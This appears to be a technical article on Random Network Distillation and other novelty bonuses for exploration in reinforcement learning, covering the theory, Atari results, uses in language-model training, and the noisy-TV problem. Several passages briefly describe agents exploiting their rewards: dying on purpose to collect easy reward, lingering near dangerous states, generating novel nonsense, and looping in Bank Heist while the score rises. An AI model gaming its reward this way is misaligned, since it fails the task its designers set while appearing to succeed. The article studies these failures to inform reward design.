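The first two rows show what a designer would want. However, the point (2, 0) ends with a score of 0 although the agent has never visited it, and (100, 0) would too. The predictor has learned the right rule for every point on the line through these points, so the score there is 0 whether or not the agent has visited.

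The last row shows a different problem. Before training, (2, 1) scores 0 only because the target happens to equal the predictor's starting output. Using many random outputs makes such coincidences unlikely, since all of them would have to match at once. More outputs do not help with (2, 0), because if the target had 128 linear outputs, training on (1, 0) would teach the predictor how each output depends on x₁, and all 128 errors at (2, 0) would be zero.

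Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, found two irregularities in RND's novelty scores. Before training, every state is equally new, so the scores should be equal, but they were uneven. After training, the scores should follow the count-based bonus 1/√n, but they matched it poorly. The researchers measured each mismatch as a KL divergence and compared RND with their own variant, DRND. Before training, the divergence was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for DRND. After training, it was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for DRND, but both figures had a spread of about 0.04, so the improvement after training is less certain.

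DRND uses several frozen targets and picks one at random each time the predictor trains on a state. Suppose there are two, and their outputs for some state are 1 and 3. The predictor learns either 1 or 3 after one visit, and something close to their average, 2, after many. The distance between its output and 2 therefore tends to shrink as the number of visits, n, grows, and can be used to estimate n. Yang and colleagues prove that a simple statistic, here the squared output minus 4, equals 1/n on average. After one visit, the statistic is either −3 or 5, which average to the correct value of 1 but are both far from it, so for rarely visited states they rely more on the squared distance between the predictor's output and the targets' average. The proof assumes that the predictor stores the exact average for each state, which a network with shared parameters can only approximate.

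### The connection with ensembles

If the score depends on generalisation, it may be better read as a measure of uncertainty than as a rough count. This reading starts from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), which measures uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, and adds a frozen random network to each member. Each member's trainable part learns to compensate for its random part where there is data, but elsewhere the random parts still differ, so the members disagree.

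Burda and colleagues noticed that if the correct answer is always zero, the trainable part has to cancel the frozen part exactly. This is equivalent to RND apart from a minus sign, and each RND output corresponds to one ensemble member.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, turned this analogy into a theorem for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Half the expected RND error on any input equals the variance of a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks that differ only in their random starting parameters. (One formula in the paper omits the half, but the proof includes it.)

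The proof uses the *neural tangent kernel*, Θ(x, x′), which measures how far a small training step on x′ moves the network's output on x. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel does not depend on the random starting parameters and stays constant throughout training. This makes it possible to write down the final error. For a single training point x₁, it is

ε(x) = ε₀(x) − [Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁)] × ε₀(x₁),

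where ε₀ is the predictor's output minus the target's before training. Training removes the error at x₁ and changes the error elsewhere in proportion to the kernel.

The two-number predictor follows the same formula, with the kernel x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, where subscripts mark the coordinates. The starting error at (1, 0) is −1. At (2, 0) the starting error is −2 and the kernel ratio is 2, so the final error is −2 − 2 × (−1) = 0. At (0, 1) the ratio is 0, so the starting error of 2 remains and the score is 4, as in the table.

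To see where the half comes from, suppose each member of an ensemble starts with random weights of variance 1, and all members then train on (1, 0) with the same label. At (0, 1), each member outputs its own starting value of w₂, so the ensemble's variance is 1. In an RND pair with equally random weights, the error at (0, 1) is the difference between two such values, one from the predictor and one from the target, so its expected square is 2, twice the ensemble's variance.

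The ensemble's training labels do not affect its variance in this calculation, and they do not appear in Zanger and colleagues' general formula either. This is why a meaningless target can be useful. In the idealised case, RND measures how uncertain a network would be after learning any task from the same inputs.

The equivalence also means that an ensemble fails to detect the same unvisited states as RND. At (2, 0), every member outputs twice the label it learned at (1, 0), so there is no disagreement. If the true relationship were linear, this agreement would be justified. But ensemble variance and RND error both measure whether the model can infer the answer at a state, not whether the agent has visited it.

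Practical versions of RND have many outputs, which share most of their parameters but are still statistically independent at infinite width. The average error over K outputs then has the same distribution as the variance of K + 1 separate networks, again up to the factor of 2, so a pair of networks with 128 outputs each would replace 129 networks. The standard deviation of the score across random initialisations is 141% of its mean with one output and 12.5% with 128.

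### Building a target that gives a Bayesian posterior

In Bayesian inference, a *prior* distribution describes which functions are plausible before any data arrive, and a *posterior* describes which remain plausible afterwards. The posterior's spread at an input measures epistemic uncertainty there. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* showed that uncertainty estimates from fitting random networks never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they approach zero as data accumulate.

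Zanger and colleagues obtain an exact match only by changing the target. Standard RND involves one kernel that describes how untrained random networks vary and another, the tangent kernel, that describes how training on one input affects predictions for other inputs. In the Bayesian formula for an infinitely wide network, the tangent kernel has both roles.

Their solution uses the fact that the tangent kernel is a sum of contributions from the network's layers. The random variation of the untrained predictor equals the last layer's contribution, so the target has to supply the contributions of all the earlier layers. To build this target, they take the gradient of the predictor's initial output with respect to its parameters and multiply it by an independent random vector whose entries for the last layer are set to zero. The target is still fixed and random, but its variation and the predictor's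 now add up to the full tangent kernel.

With this target, each output's signed error is a draw from the posterior, shifted to have mean zero. Adding one of these errors to an estimate of the average prediction gives one plausible function. A network with K outputs gives up to K independent draws, whereas an ordinary ensemble would need a separately trained network for each draw.

### How far the theory applies to a real agent

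Zanger and colleagues tested their results with two-layer networks, using 10 training points and 5,000 test points drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian. They compared an ensemble of 512 networks with a single RND model with 512 outputs. As the networks became wider, the gap between ensemble variance and RND error shrank sharply for both the standard and the Bayesian versions, and it was already shrinking at practical widths.

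That supports the use of infinite width as an approximation. The experiment kept the theory's other conditions, though, including fixed data and training on the whole data set at every step, and it did not involve an agent. An agent like the one Burda and colleagues trained departs from the theory in several ways:

| Assumption | What happens in a typical agent |
|---|---|
| Infinitely wide layers and a constant tangent kernel | Layers have perhaps a few hundred units, and the kernel changes as the network learns features |
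| Very small steps on all the data at once | An optimiser takes larger steps on small random batches |
| Training to convergence | Each batch gets a few passes |
| A fixed data set | The policy changes, so new kinds of images keep arriving |
| Target and predictor with the same architecture and independent random parameters | The designer can satisfy this |

Finite width may be the least serious of these problems, since Zanger and colleagues cite work in which the theory describes sufficiently wide modern networks well. Changing data is a bigger concern because the theory assumes that the predictor has fitted everything the agent has seen, but an agent that discards each batch trains the predictor only on recent images. If the robot spends a long time in the east wing, the predictor's error in the west wing may rise again, and the score would measure how recently the robot was there as well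 as how often. Zanger and colleagues leave the effect of changing data as an open question.

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn when its data keep changing, so places the robot now visits often would keep high scores. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) treats RND as a simple case of its own method, which draws from a distribution of random networks and adds regularisation to preserve the ability to learn. Both additions were important for reliable exploration in its experiments.

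### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

A powerful enough training algorithm might find parameters that make the predictor match the target on every possible image, such as the target's own. No image would then score as novel. Burda and colleagues raise this objection and answer that ordinary gradient-based training did not generalise this far in the digit test, where the error stayed higher on rare digits than on common ones.

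The answer is convincing against the worry that the predictor will copy the target perfectly, but it is weaker as a general defence. The predictor can mislead the agent by matching the target in just one region the agent has never visited, as with (2, 0). The digit test also covered only a few kinds of image.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrate such a region in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*. They trained standard RND on points arranged in a ring, then computed novelty scores across the whole plane. Parts of the area outside the ring correctly scored high. The hole in the middle scored low even though it was far from every training point, and its scores overlapped with those on the ring.

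Their explanation is that a high score requires the predictor to generalise badly to the input and the target to vary enough there for this to cause a large error. In the two-number example, training on (1, 0) gave the predictor no information about x₂, and the score at (0, 1) was 4 only because the target depended strongly on x₂. With a target of x₁ − 0.01x₂, the score would have been 0.0001. Standard RND usually gives both networks the same architecture, so Jeong and colleagues expect the target to vary mostly in ways that the predictor finds easy to learn. This suggests a drawback to one of RND's advantages. A target that the predictor can easily represent avoids errors from limited capacity, but it is also easier to guess in places the agent has not been.

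Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, report a related weakness of RND in game-playing agents. It responded to large changes in the image but hardly at all to small ones, and its signal faded as the predictor generalised. They train the target as well as the predictor. In one version, the target learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. This slows the predictor down and makes similar states easier to distinguish, but because the target keeps changing, the predictor may have to relearn images it had already matched.

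Jeong and colleagues keep the target fixed but replace the random network with random waves. Each output is √2 cos(ω·x + b), with a random frequency ω and a random shift b. A *bandwidth* α controls how quickly the waves vary. The correlation between target values at two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2α²), so for points 1 unit apart it is 0.61 if α is 1 and 0.0003 if α is 0.25. With the smaller bandwidth, data that far away is no help in predicting the target's value, so unvisited points keep a high score. In tests on synthetic data, the new target separated the training points from their surroundings more clearly. Policies trained on recorded locomotion data also scored higher on average with the new target than with standard RND.

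The bandwidth has to suit the data. On 10 of 17 data sets, setting it to half the median distance between data points did about as well as the best value found by a search. The other seven needed a smaller fraction of the median.

A small bandwidth also makes the score more sensitive to noise. Suppose the robot's input includes ten irrelevant readings, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. By Jeong and colleagues' formula, the average correlation between the target's outputs for two observations of the same place is 0.91 if α is 1, but only 0.25 if α is 0.25. With the smaller α, the predictor has to learn the same place almost from scratch on each visit, and its error may stay high however often the robot returns. Jeong and colleagues suggest using a large bandwidth for irrelevant inputs and a small one for relevant inputs, which requires knowing which inputs are relevant.

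## Rewarding unfamiliar states so that the agent explores

A novelty score changes an agent's behaviour only once the policy has trained on it. Suppose the maze robot's score is close to 0 in the corridors it knows and 1 in a side room that it has entered twice by accident. If the designer adds the score to the task reward with a weight of 0.5, each visit to the side room earns the robot an extra 0.5. Training makes the actions that led there more likely, so the robot starts going there regularly and sometimes reaches places beyond it that it has never seen. Meanwhile, the predictor trains on images of the side room, so the score there falls to, say, 0.1. The newer places now earn more, and the policy shifts towards them.

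The robot also has to head for the side room from distant states, where the score is still 0. It does this with a *value function*, a network that estimates the return from each state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus of 0.5 is still worth 0.41 twenty steps from the room. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* explains RND's success this way. The predictor's error measures uncertainty about one state, and the value function estimates how much uncertainty the agent can encounter later, which makes the agent optimistic about regions it hardly knows.

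### Combining novelty with task reward

Burda and colleagues trained their RND agent with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. For every action, PPO estimates an *advantage*, roughly how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. The agent computes one advantage for task reward and another for novelty, then adds them with weights of 2 and 1 respectively. The sum determines whether the action becomes more or less likely.

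The size of the novelty score differs between games and changes during training, so the weights would mean little without some control over it. The agent therefore divides each score by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its intrinsic returns. If the raw score is 0.02 and the deviation is 0.5, the agent receives 0.04. In a game where both numbers are a hundred times larger, it still receives 0.04. Burda and colleagues report no test of an agent without this scaling. The scaled bonus only measures how novel a state is relative to other states. If all the scores and the deviation halve together, the bonus stays the same even though everything has become more familiar, so it would work poorly as an alarm for unfamiliar states.

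In Atari games, the return usually stops at "game over". Burda and colleagues kept that rule for task reward but let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. They give the example of a player attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. Suppose the manoeuvre succeeds one time in ten, the secret room offers an intrinsic return of 20, and staying in known rooms offers 8. If the return stops at game over, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the agent avoids it. If a failed attempt leads to a new game with an intrinsic return of 7, the attempt is worth 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3, slightly more than staying in known rooms. If the task return also continued past game over, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

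In the game Montezuma's Revenge, with novelty as the only reward, agents whose intrinsic return continued past game over found more rooms than agents whose return stopped there. They also got higher game scores, which they were not trained to raise. When Burda and colleagues added task reward, the first group still found more rooms, but the two groups' average scores were about the same.

Because the two returns end at different times, the agent estimates them separately, with two outputs on the value network, and adds the estimates. Burda and colleagues also expected the separation to help because the task reward for an event stays fixed while the novelty reward fades. But when both returns stopped at game over, so that either design would work, a single output did slightly better than two. They kept two outputs because the rest of the design requires them.

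Separate outputs for task reward and novelty also allow a separate discount factor for each. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its value with a factor of 0.99 and 61% with a factor of 0.999. Raising the factor for task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Raising the factor for novelty as well lowered scores, although the same change had helped the novelty-only agent find more rooms. This may be because distant novelty fades before the policy has learned to reach it, but the experiments don't test this.

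Small differences in results between these variants are weak evidence that one is better than another, because when Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten new runs, the results differed greatly from the earlier ones. They suspect that a few early choices, such as leaving the first room to the left or the right, largely determine how a run turns out.

A designer can also avoid weighing the two rewards against each other by using them at different times. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) first trained agents with RND as the only reward, and then on task reward alone. They tested the agents on a survival game and two sets of simulated robot tasks. Agents that planned with a learned world model in both phases generally explored better and learned the later tasks better than agents without one.

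### The 2018 Atari results

Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms on its first level, with keys, locked doors and many ways to die. By 2018, algorithms without a special exploration method reliably scored about 2,500 on it. The best methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half the rooms.

Most of Burda and colleagues' runs lasted 30,000 rounds of play on 128 parallel copies of a game, or about 1.97 billion frames. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using the new one, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

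| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

The bonus clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. In Gravitar, the RND agent was not consistently better than plain PPO, and in Pitfall! neither agent found any positive reward. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge and occasionally finished the level. More computation also helped, and agents playing 1,024 copies of the game at once reached an average score of 10,070.

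Burda and colleagues also tried other bonuses while keeping the rest of the agent the same. With an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the bonus, the agent's results fell between those of RND and plain PPO. With the error in predicting the next observation, it scored only 400 on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Dangerous states and distant rewards

Once the RND agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with objects that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. They suggest that the agent does this because such states are hard to reach and therefore rare in its past experience.

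If that is right, danger helps keep the novelty score high. A robot can give its predictor a thousand images of a safe corridor, but only two or three of the edge of a pit before it falls, so the edge stays unfamiliar for much longer. Letting the intrinsic return continue past game over probably makes danger more attractive, because the agent no longer loses its future novelty reward when it dies. Dying does little harm in a video game, but in a physical robot the same design would reward the behaviour its owner most wants to prevent.

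The agent also failed at a puzzle that requires planning. The last room of the first level lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To open the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier ones shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the agent got too little intrinsic reward for saving keys and saved them only rarely, by luck.

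The discount factor accounts for part of this. If the locked room is 500 steps away, its novelty is discounted to 0.7% of its full value when the agent decides whether to spend a key. The novelty score may also be too weak, since carrying a spare key changes only a few pixels, and Pecháč and colleagues found that RND hardly responds to small changes in an image. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus is enough for local exploration, such as trying out an object to see what happens, but not for coordinated decisions over long periods.

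### What has surpassed RND

Newer methods now score far higher than the 2018 results. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) compares its own method with RND, with two later methods that also train a policy on intrinsic reward (MEME and BYOL-Hindsight), and with Go-Explore, which returns to promising states it has saved.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
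|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (read from a graph) | about 14,517 | about 16,211 | about 2,328 |
| Go-Explore, without knowledge of the game | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

Mhammedi and Cohan still use RND error as their novelty score, but they don't train a policy to seek it. Their algorithm runs many copies of the game and takes a short burst of almost random actions in each. It then selects the surviving copy with the most task reward, breaking ties by highest RND error. Copies in which the character has died restart from the selected copy's saved position. In a second phase, a policy learns from the best sequences found, starting near the end of each sequence and working backwards.

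When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND score from the choice of winner, exploration failed. The method therefore still needed the novelty score, and the improvement came from using it to direct a search. The search took 400 million frames per run on Montezuma's Revenge, although training the final policy took far more. The method also depends on restoring saved positions, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical robot.

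Agents that can't restore a saved position still find these games hard. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, trained an agent called Wayfarer on 200 million frames from a single copy of each game. Wayfarer learns *options*, skills that last many steps, and treats each one as a single decision. It doesn't use prediction error to learn them, but a map-like representation of which observations lie close together in time. In Private Eye, one option led the character to a gun that otherwise takes about 600 correct decisions to reach. This directly addresses the weakness in long-range exploration, but neither Wayfarer nor the agents it was compared with got a positive score on Pitfall!.

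### Novelty bonuses for language models

Researchers now also use novelty bonuses when training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model generates several solutions to a mathematics problem, the program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. The model can only learn from solutions it generates, and these tend to become less varied during training. A bonus for unusual solutions is meant to counteract this.

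*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* shows how adding an RND bonus directly can go wrong. Even this version gave the bonus only to correct solutions, because a model rewarded for any novel text could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. DAPO is a standard algorithm for training models on mathematics problems.

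| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 43.42 |
| DAPO | 45.63 |
| DAPO with an RND bonus | 45.08 |
| DAPO for four times as many steps | 47.28 |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.93 |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.81 |

The bonus lowered accuracy by only about half a point, but it also did so in the two other models tested. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions to below the original model's. The mathematics reward could not correct this damage because it depends only on mathematics answers.

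The last two rows of the table show a different arrangement, which uses two copies of the model. The first copy, the explorer, trains with the bonus. A filter keeps the explorer's shortest correct solution to each problem, and the second copy, the student, learns from those solutions and then trains with a reward for correctness alone. This arrangement used the same total number of reinforcement learning updates as ordinary DAPO. Replacing RND with either of two other novelty measures in the one-round version lowered the score by at most 1.6 points, and both variants still beat DAPO, so the gain does not depend on prediction error in particular.

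Other researchers keep a single model and restrict the bonus. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting similar solutions, but most solutions fell into the same few groups. They then rewarded solutions that the model itself had assigned a low probability. They capped the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward, so the bonus for an unusual wrong answer could never exceed the penalty. When they kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 50.6%. With a bonus of constant weight, it stayed at 48.2%.

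The effect of the bonus also depends on when it is added. Many of these algorithms score each solution relative to others for the same problem, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If four solutions receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the first solution also gets a novelty bonus of 1 before this normalisation, the scores become about 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The second solution is still correct but now gets less than a third of the credit. *ExTra* (2026) avoids this by adding the bonus after normalisation, which here would give 2, 1, −1 and −1. It measures novelty by comparing each solution with a memory of earlier ones.

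A novelty score can influence a language model without any reward. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) trains a small network to predict the model's internal state and uses the prediction error as a novelty score while the model is writing. A larger error shifts the next-word probabilities further towards less expected directions.

### Agents that act through language

Some language models act in an environment over many turns, which is closer to the maze robot's situation. In *What You Think is What You See*, an agent describes in words what it expects to see next, and its bonus is the mismatch between that description and the next image. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the bonus raised the success rate from 0.61 to 0.74 when task reward was rare. The average over five kinds of task rose less, from 0.76 to 0.80.

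Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalize familiar observations instead of rewarding new ones. Their agent loses a little reward whenever it receives an observation it has already had in the same episode. Suppose a text-controlled household robot tries to put a cup into a closed microwave and reads that nothing happened. If every failed action produces the same message, the robot loses reward for each failure after the first, whichever action caused it. Success rates rose on a household simulation and an online shopping task, and the agents repeated themselves less. The penalty avoids drawing the agent towards irrelevant novelty, but it could punish a necessary return to a room that looks the same as before.

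An agent that reaches new information may not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) reports experiments that placed task solutions in the environments of language-model agents. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, in over 90% of attempts they saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. A bonus for reaching new states would not fix this, since the agents were already reaching this information.

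Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity at all. Generating many answers, raising the randomness of the output or searching a tree of possible continuations produces variety, but the network that produces it stays the same. They propose reserving the word "curious" for systems that meet four conditions:

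- The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Those predictions improve from what it observes during the current episode.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- The improvement outlasts the text that the model can hold in view at once.

A fifth condition, that the system chooses what to investigate, applies only to open-ended work. The bonus used by Dai and colleagues measures how unlikely the model's own text is and involves no prediction about an environment, so it is not curiosity by this standard.

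A language model's predictions can improve during an episode as observations accumulate in its input, so one could object that it does learn. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but they reply that such an agent still chooses its actions for the sake of the task, and that the improvement disappears once the observations are no longer in its input.

The argument is mainly about definitions, and it doesn't show that a curious agent would do better at any task. A strict reading of the first condition would exclude even the RND agent that explored Montezuma's Revenge, because its predictor only learns to match a fixed function of the current image. The distinction is still useful to designers, because variety in an agent's output is weak evidence that the agent is learning about its surroundings. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open how to weigh curiosity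 against task reward when an agent's actions can include anything it can write.

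## Testing whether high error is only noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error may stay at a source of randomness, where the error never fades. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*, after the example of a robot that never leaves a television showing static.

### Why the agent ends up at the coin

Suppose the maze robot's reward is the squared error of its world model, and the robot finds a machine that tosses a fair coin. If tails is 0 and heads is 1, the best forecast is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 on every toss, as it did for the chance door.

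The robot also finds a lever that always rings the same bell. This event is new to the model, so the prediction error starts at 1, and it halves with each pull. The first three pulls earn the robot 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The fourth earns only 0.125, and from then on the robot earns more from tossing the coin. However many times it pulls the lever, the total reward never exceeds 2, the amount it gets from eight tosses.

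The robot would still get reward from other new levers, but it has to reach them first. If each one is more than four steps away and there is no reward along the way, the robot gets more reward per step by staying at the coin. New levers also become scarcer as the robot explores, while the coin keeps giving reward.

If the score is negative log-probability, an agent with a perfect model still receives an average reward equal to the event's *entropy*, a measure of its randomness. The entropy is 0.69 for a fair coin and 1.79 for a fair die, so the robot would leave the coin for the die. Burda and colleagues point out that such an agent looks for the most random transitions it can find.

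Researchers knew that noise could attract an agent rewarded for prediction error long before they tested this at scale. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a world of red boxes, each with a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes full of white noise. An agent rewarded for error has no reason to prefer the red boxes, since both kinds are hard to predict at first and only the noise remains so. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) gives the example of a television showing white noise, which robots watch for long periods unless their reward depends on improvement in prediction.

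### The television in the maze

In August 2018, Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment into their nine-room maze because they had not noticed the problem in their game experiments. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel.

The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features. A changed channel, like the open chance door, is evidence of what the agent did, so training encourages the inverse-dynamics encoder to represent it.

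After much longer training, some agents did escape the trap and reach the goal consistently. Task reward may have helped them, since it stays the same size however often the agent collects it, but the experiment was not designed to test this. An agent with no task reward might never have left the trap.

### Traps that nobody planted

Two months later, Burda and colleagues found the noisy-television problem in an ordinary game, Montezuma's Revenge. An agent whose bonus was its error in predicting random features of the next image ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged only 400 points, far fewer than an agent with no bonus.

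The cause was the rule that sometimes made the game repeat the agent's previous action. When the agent was close to the boundary between two rooms, neither it nor its model could predict whether its next step would take it across.

That rule applied everywhere in the game, but it produces larger prediction errors at the boundary between rooms. Suppose a repeated action leaves the character in the wrong room on a quarter of attempts, and the squared distance between the two rooms' features is 16. The best possible prediction then has an average squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 × 16 = 3. In the middle of a room, the same repeat shifts the character by only a few pixels. If the squared distance between the features of the two possible images is 0.16, the error is 0.03. A small amount of randomness therefore gives the agent a large reward wherever chance determines which of two very different images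 comes next.

The agent behaved similarly in Private Eye, where it averaged 33 points, and in Pitfall!. In Venture, the same bonus worked almost as well as RND, with 1,712 points against 1,859. Success in one game therefore doesn't show that the bonus is safe in another.

An agent can also be caught in a stochastic trap while its game score rises. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in Bank Heist, a game in which a getaway car drives through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Each time the car enters or leaves a maze, the banks move to random places. An agent rewarded only for errors in predicting inverse-dynamics features learned to go in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car,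 but the share of the maze that the car covered fell sharply.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) separates noise already in the scene from noise the agent triggers, for example by pressing a button on a remote control. It represents the next observation as g(s′, a) + ε, where g is the part that follows from the new state and the action, and ε is noise unrelated to how the environment works. As ε grows, a prediction-error reward depends more on noise.

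Burda and colleagues warn that the other lasting causes of error can trap an agent in the same way, even in a world with no randomness.

| Source of the error | Example in the maze | What would lower the error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the scene | A screen that always shows static | A prediction target that leaves out the screen |
| Noise the agent triggers | A button that picks a random channel | A target that leaves out the channel, which inverse-dynamics features may not do |
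| Hidden information | A door that opens only if the robot carries a key, which its camera does not show | Giving the model the missing input |
| A pattern too hard for the model | A door that opens when the number on its panel is prime | A larger model or better training |

Noise attracts an agent only if the agent can get more of it in some places than in others. A noisy screen on one wall of one room gives the agent a reason to stay where it can see the screen. Static that covers the same part of every image adds about the same amount to every reward, so it gives the agent no reason to stay anywhere, though it may hide the useful differences between rewards.

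Inverse-dynamics features should remove scene noise, and the agent that Pathak and colleagues tested in Doom coped with white noise. A later maze test in *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* included a television showing 21 by 21 random pixels that changed at every step, whatever the agent did. The agent with the intrinsic curiosity module soon stopped exploring when trained from scratch. The paper's own method, which uses a memory of past observations, also got worse, but by less. So the encoder may fail to filter out static even though its training task gives it no reason to keep it.

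Hidden information is easy to mistake for randomness. Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that Atari games are deterministic, so the new positions of the banks presumably depend on a variable in the program that never appears on the screen. This makes no difference to the agent, but it matters to the designer because a model that received the hidden variable could learn to predict the banks, whereas no extra input would help it predict a fair coin toss.

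### When RND gets stuck too

RND scores the image that follows a random event instead of predicting the event, so an agent earns almost no novelty reward for crossing between two rooms that the predictor has learned. A screen that shows a new image every time is harder for RND to handle.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They gave the agent an extra action that replaced the next game frame with a tiled grey photograph from a large collection. RND explored well without this action but got stuck when it was available, as did an agent that used inverse-dynamics features. The researchers conclude that RND is vulnerable when the trap contains many new images.

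*Curiosity-Critic* reports a cleaner comparison, in which only the input to RND changes. The environment is a 30-by-30 grid whose cells each have a screen of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell's screen never changes. In the right half, every pixel is a fresh coin toss on every visit. A world model learns to predict the screen from the cell's position, and the researchers measured its error on the left half after 35,000 steps.

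| Reward for the agent | Mean error on the fixed screens |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, with the screen as input | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND, with the position as input | 2.22 |

The error is the distance between the predicted and actual screens. A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.07 on any screen, fixed or random. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore ended the experiment with a model that had retained almost nothing about the half it could have learned.

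With 200 pixels there are about 10⁶⁰ possible screens, so the static practically never repeats, and RND got stuck when its input was the screen. It did not get stuck when its input was the position, which has only 900 possible values. But choosing the position as input requires the designer to know in advance that the screen is irrelevant.

### A test procedure

These steps help to narrow down the cause of a high error:

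1. Return the agent to one state many times, let the model train as usual, and plot the error against the number of visits.
2. Plant a source of noise in the environment.
3. Measure how much time the agent spends there.
4. Repeat the run in a copy of the environment without the noise.

One test is to plot the prediction error as training continues. If the error falls towards zero, the model was short of data and the score was working as intended. If it levels off well above zero, a shortage of data doesn't fully explain it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran a small version of this test with pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a zero was always followed by the same image, and an image of a one by a random digit from two to nine. An ordinary network soon predicted the zeros well, but its error on the random pairs stayed much higher throughout training.

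Errors vary a lot from visit to visit, so the plot should show averages over many visits. It also helps to show, on the same axes, the error for a state known to be learnable. If both errors level off at the same height, the problem is probably in the model or its training.

A plateau in prediction error is not enough to identify its cause. In a simulator, the designer can restore a saved state and repeat one action a hundred times, with a new random seed each time. If the outcomes differ, the environment is random at that point. If the outcomes are identical but the model still predicts that kind of event badly in ordinary play, the designer can add the missing variables to the input, then enlarge the model, then train it for longer, and see which change reduces the error.

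For RND, the plot needs a second line showing the prediction error on one stored image from the suspicious place, measured again after every round of training. If this error falls while the error on each new visit stays high, the place is producing new images faster than the predictor can generalise over them.

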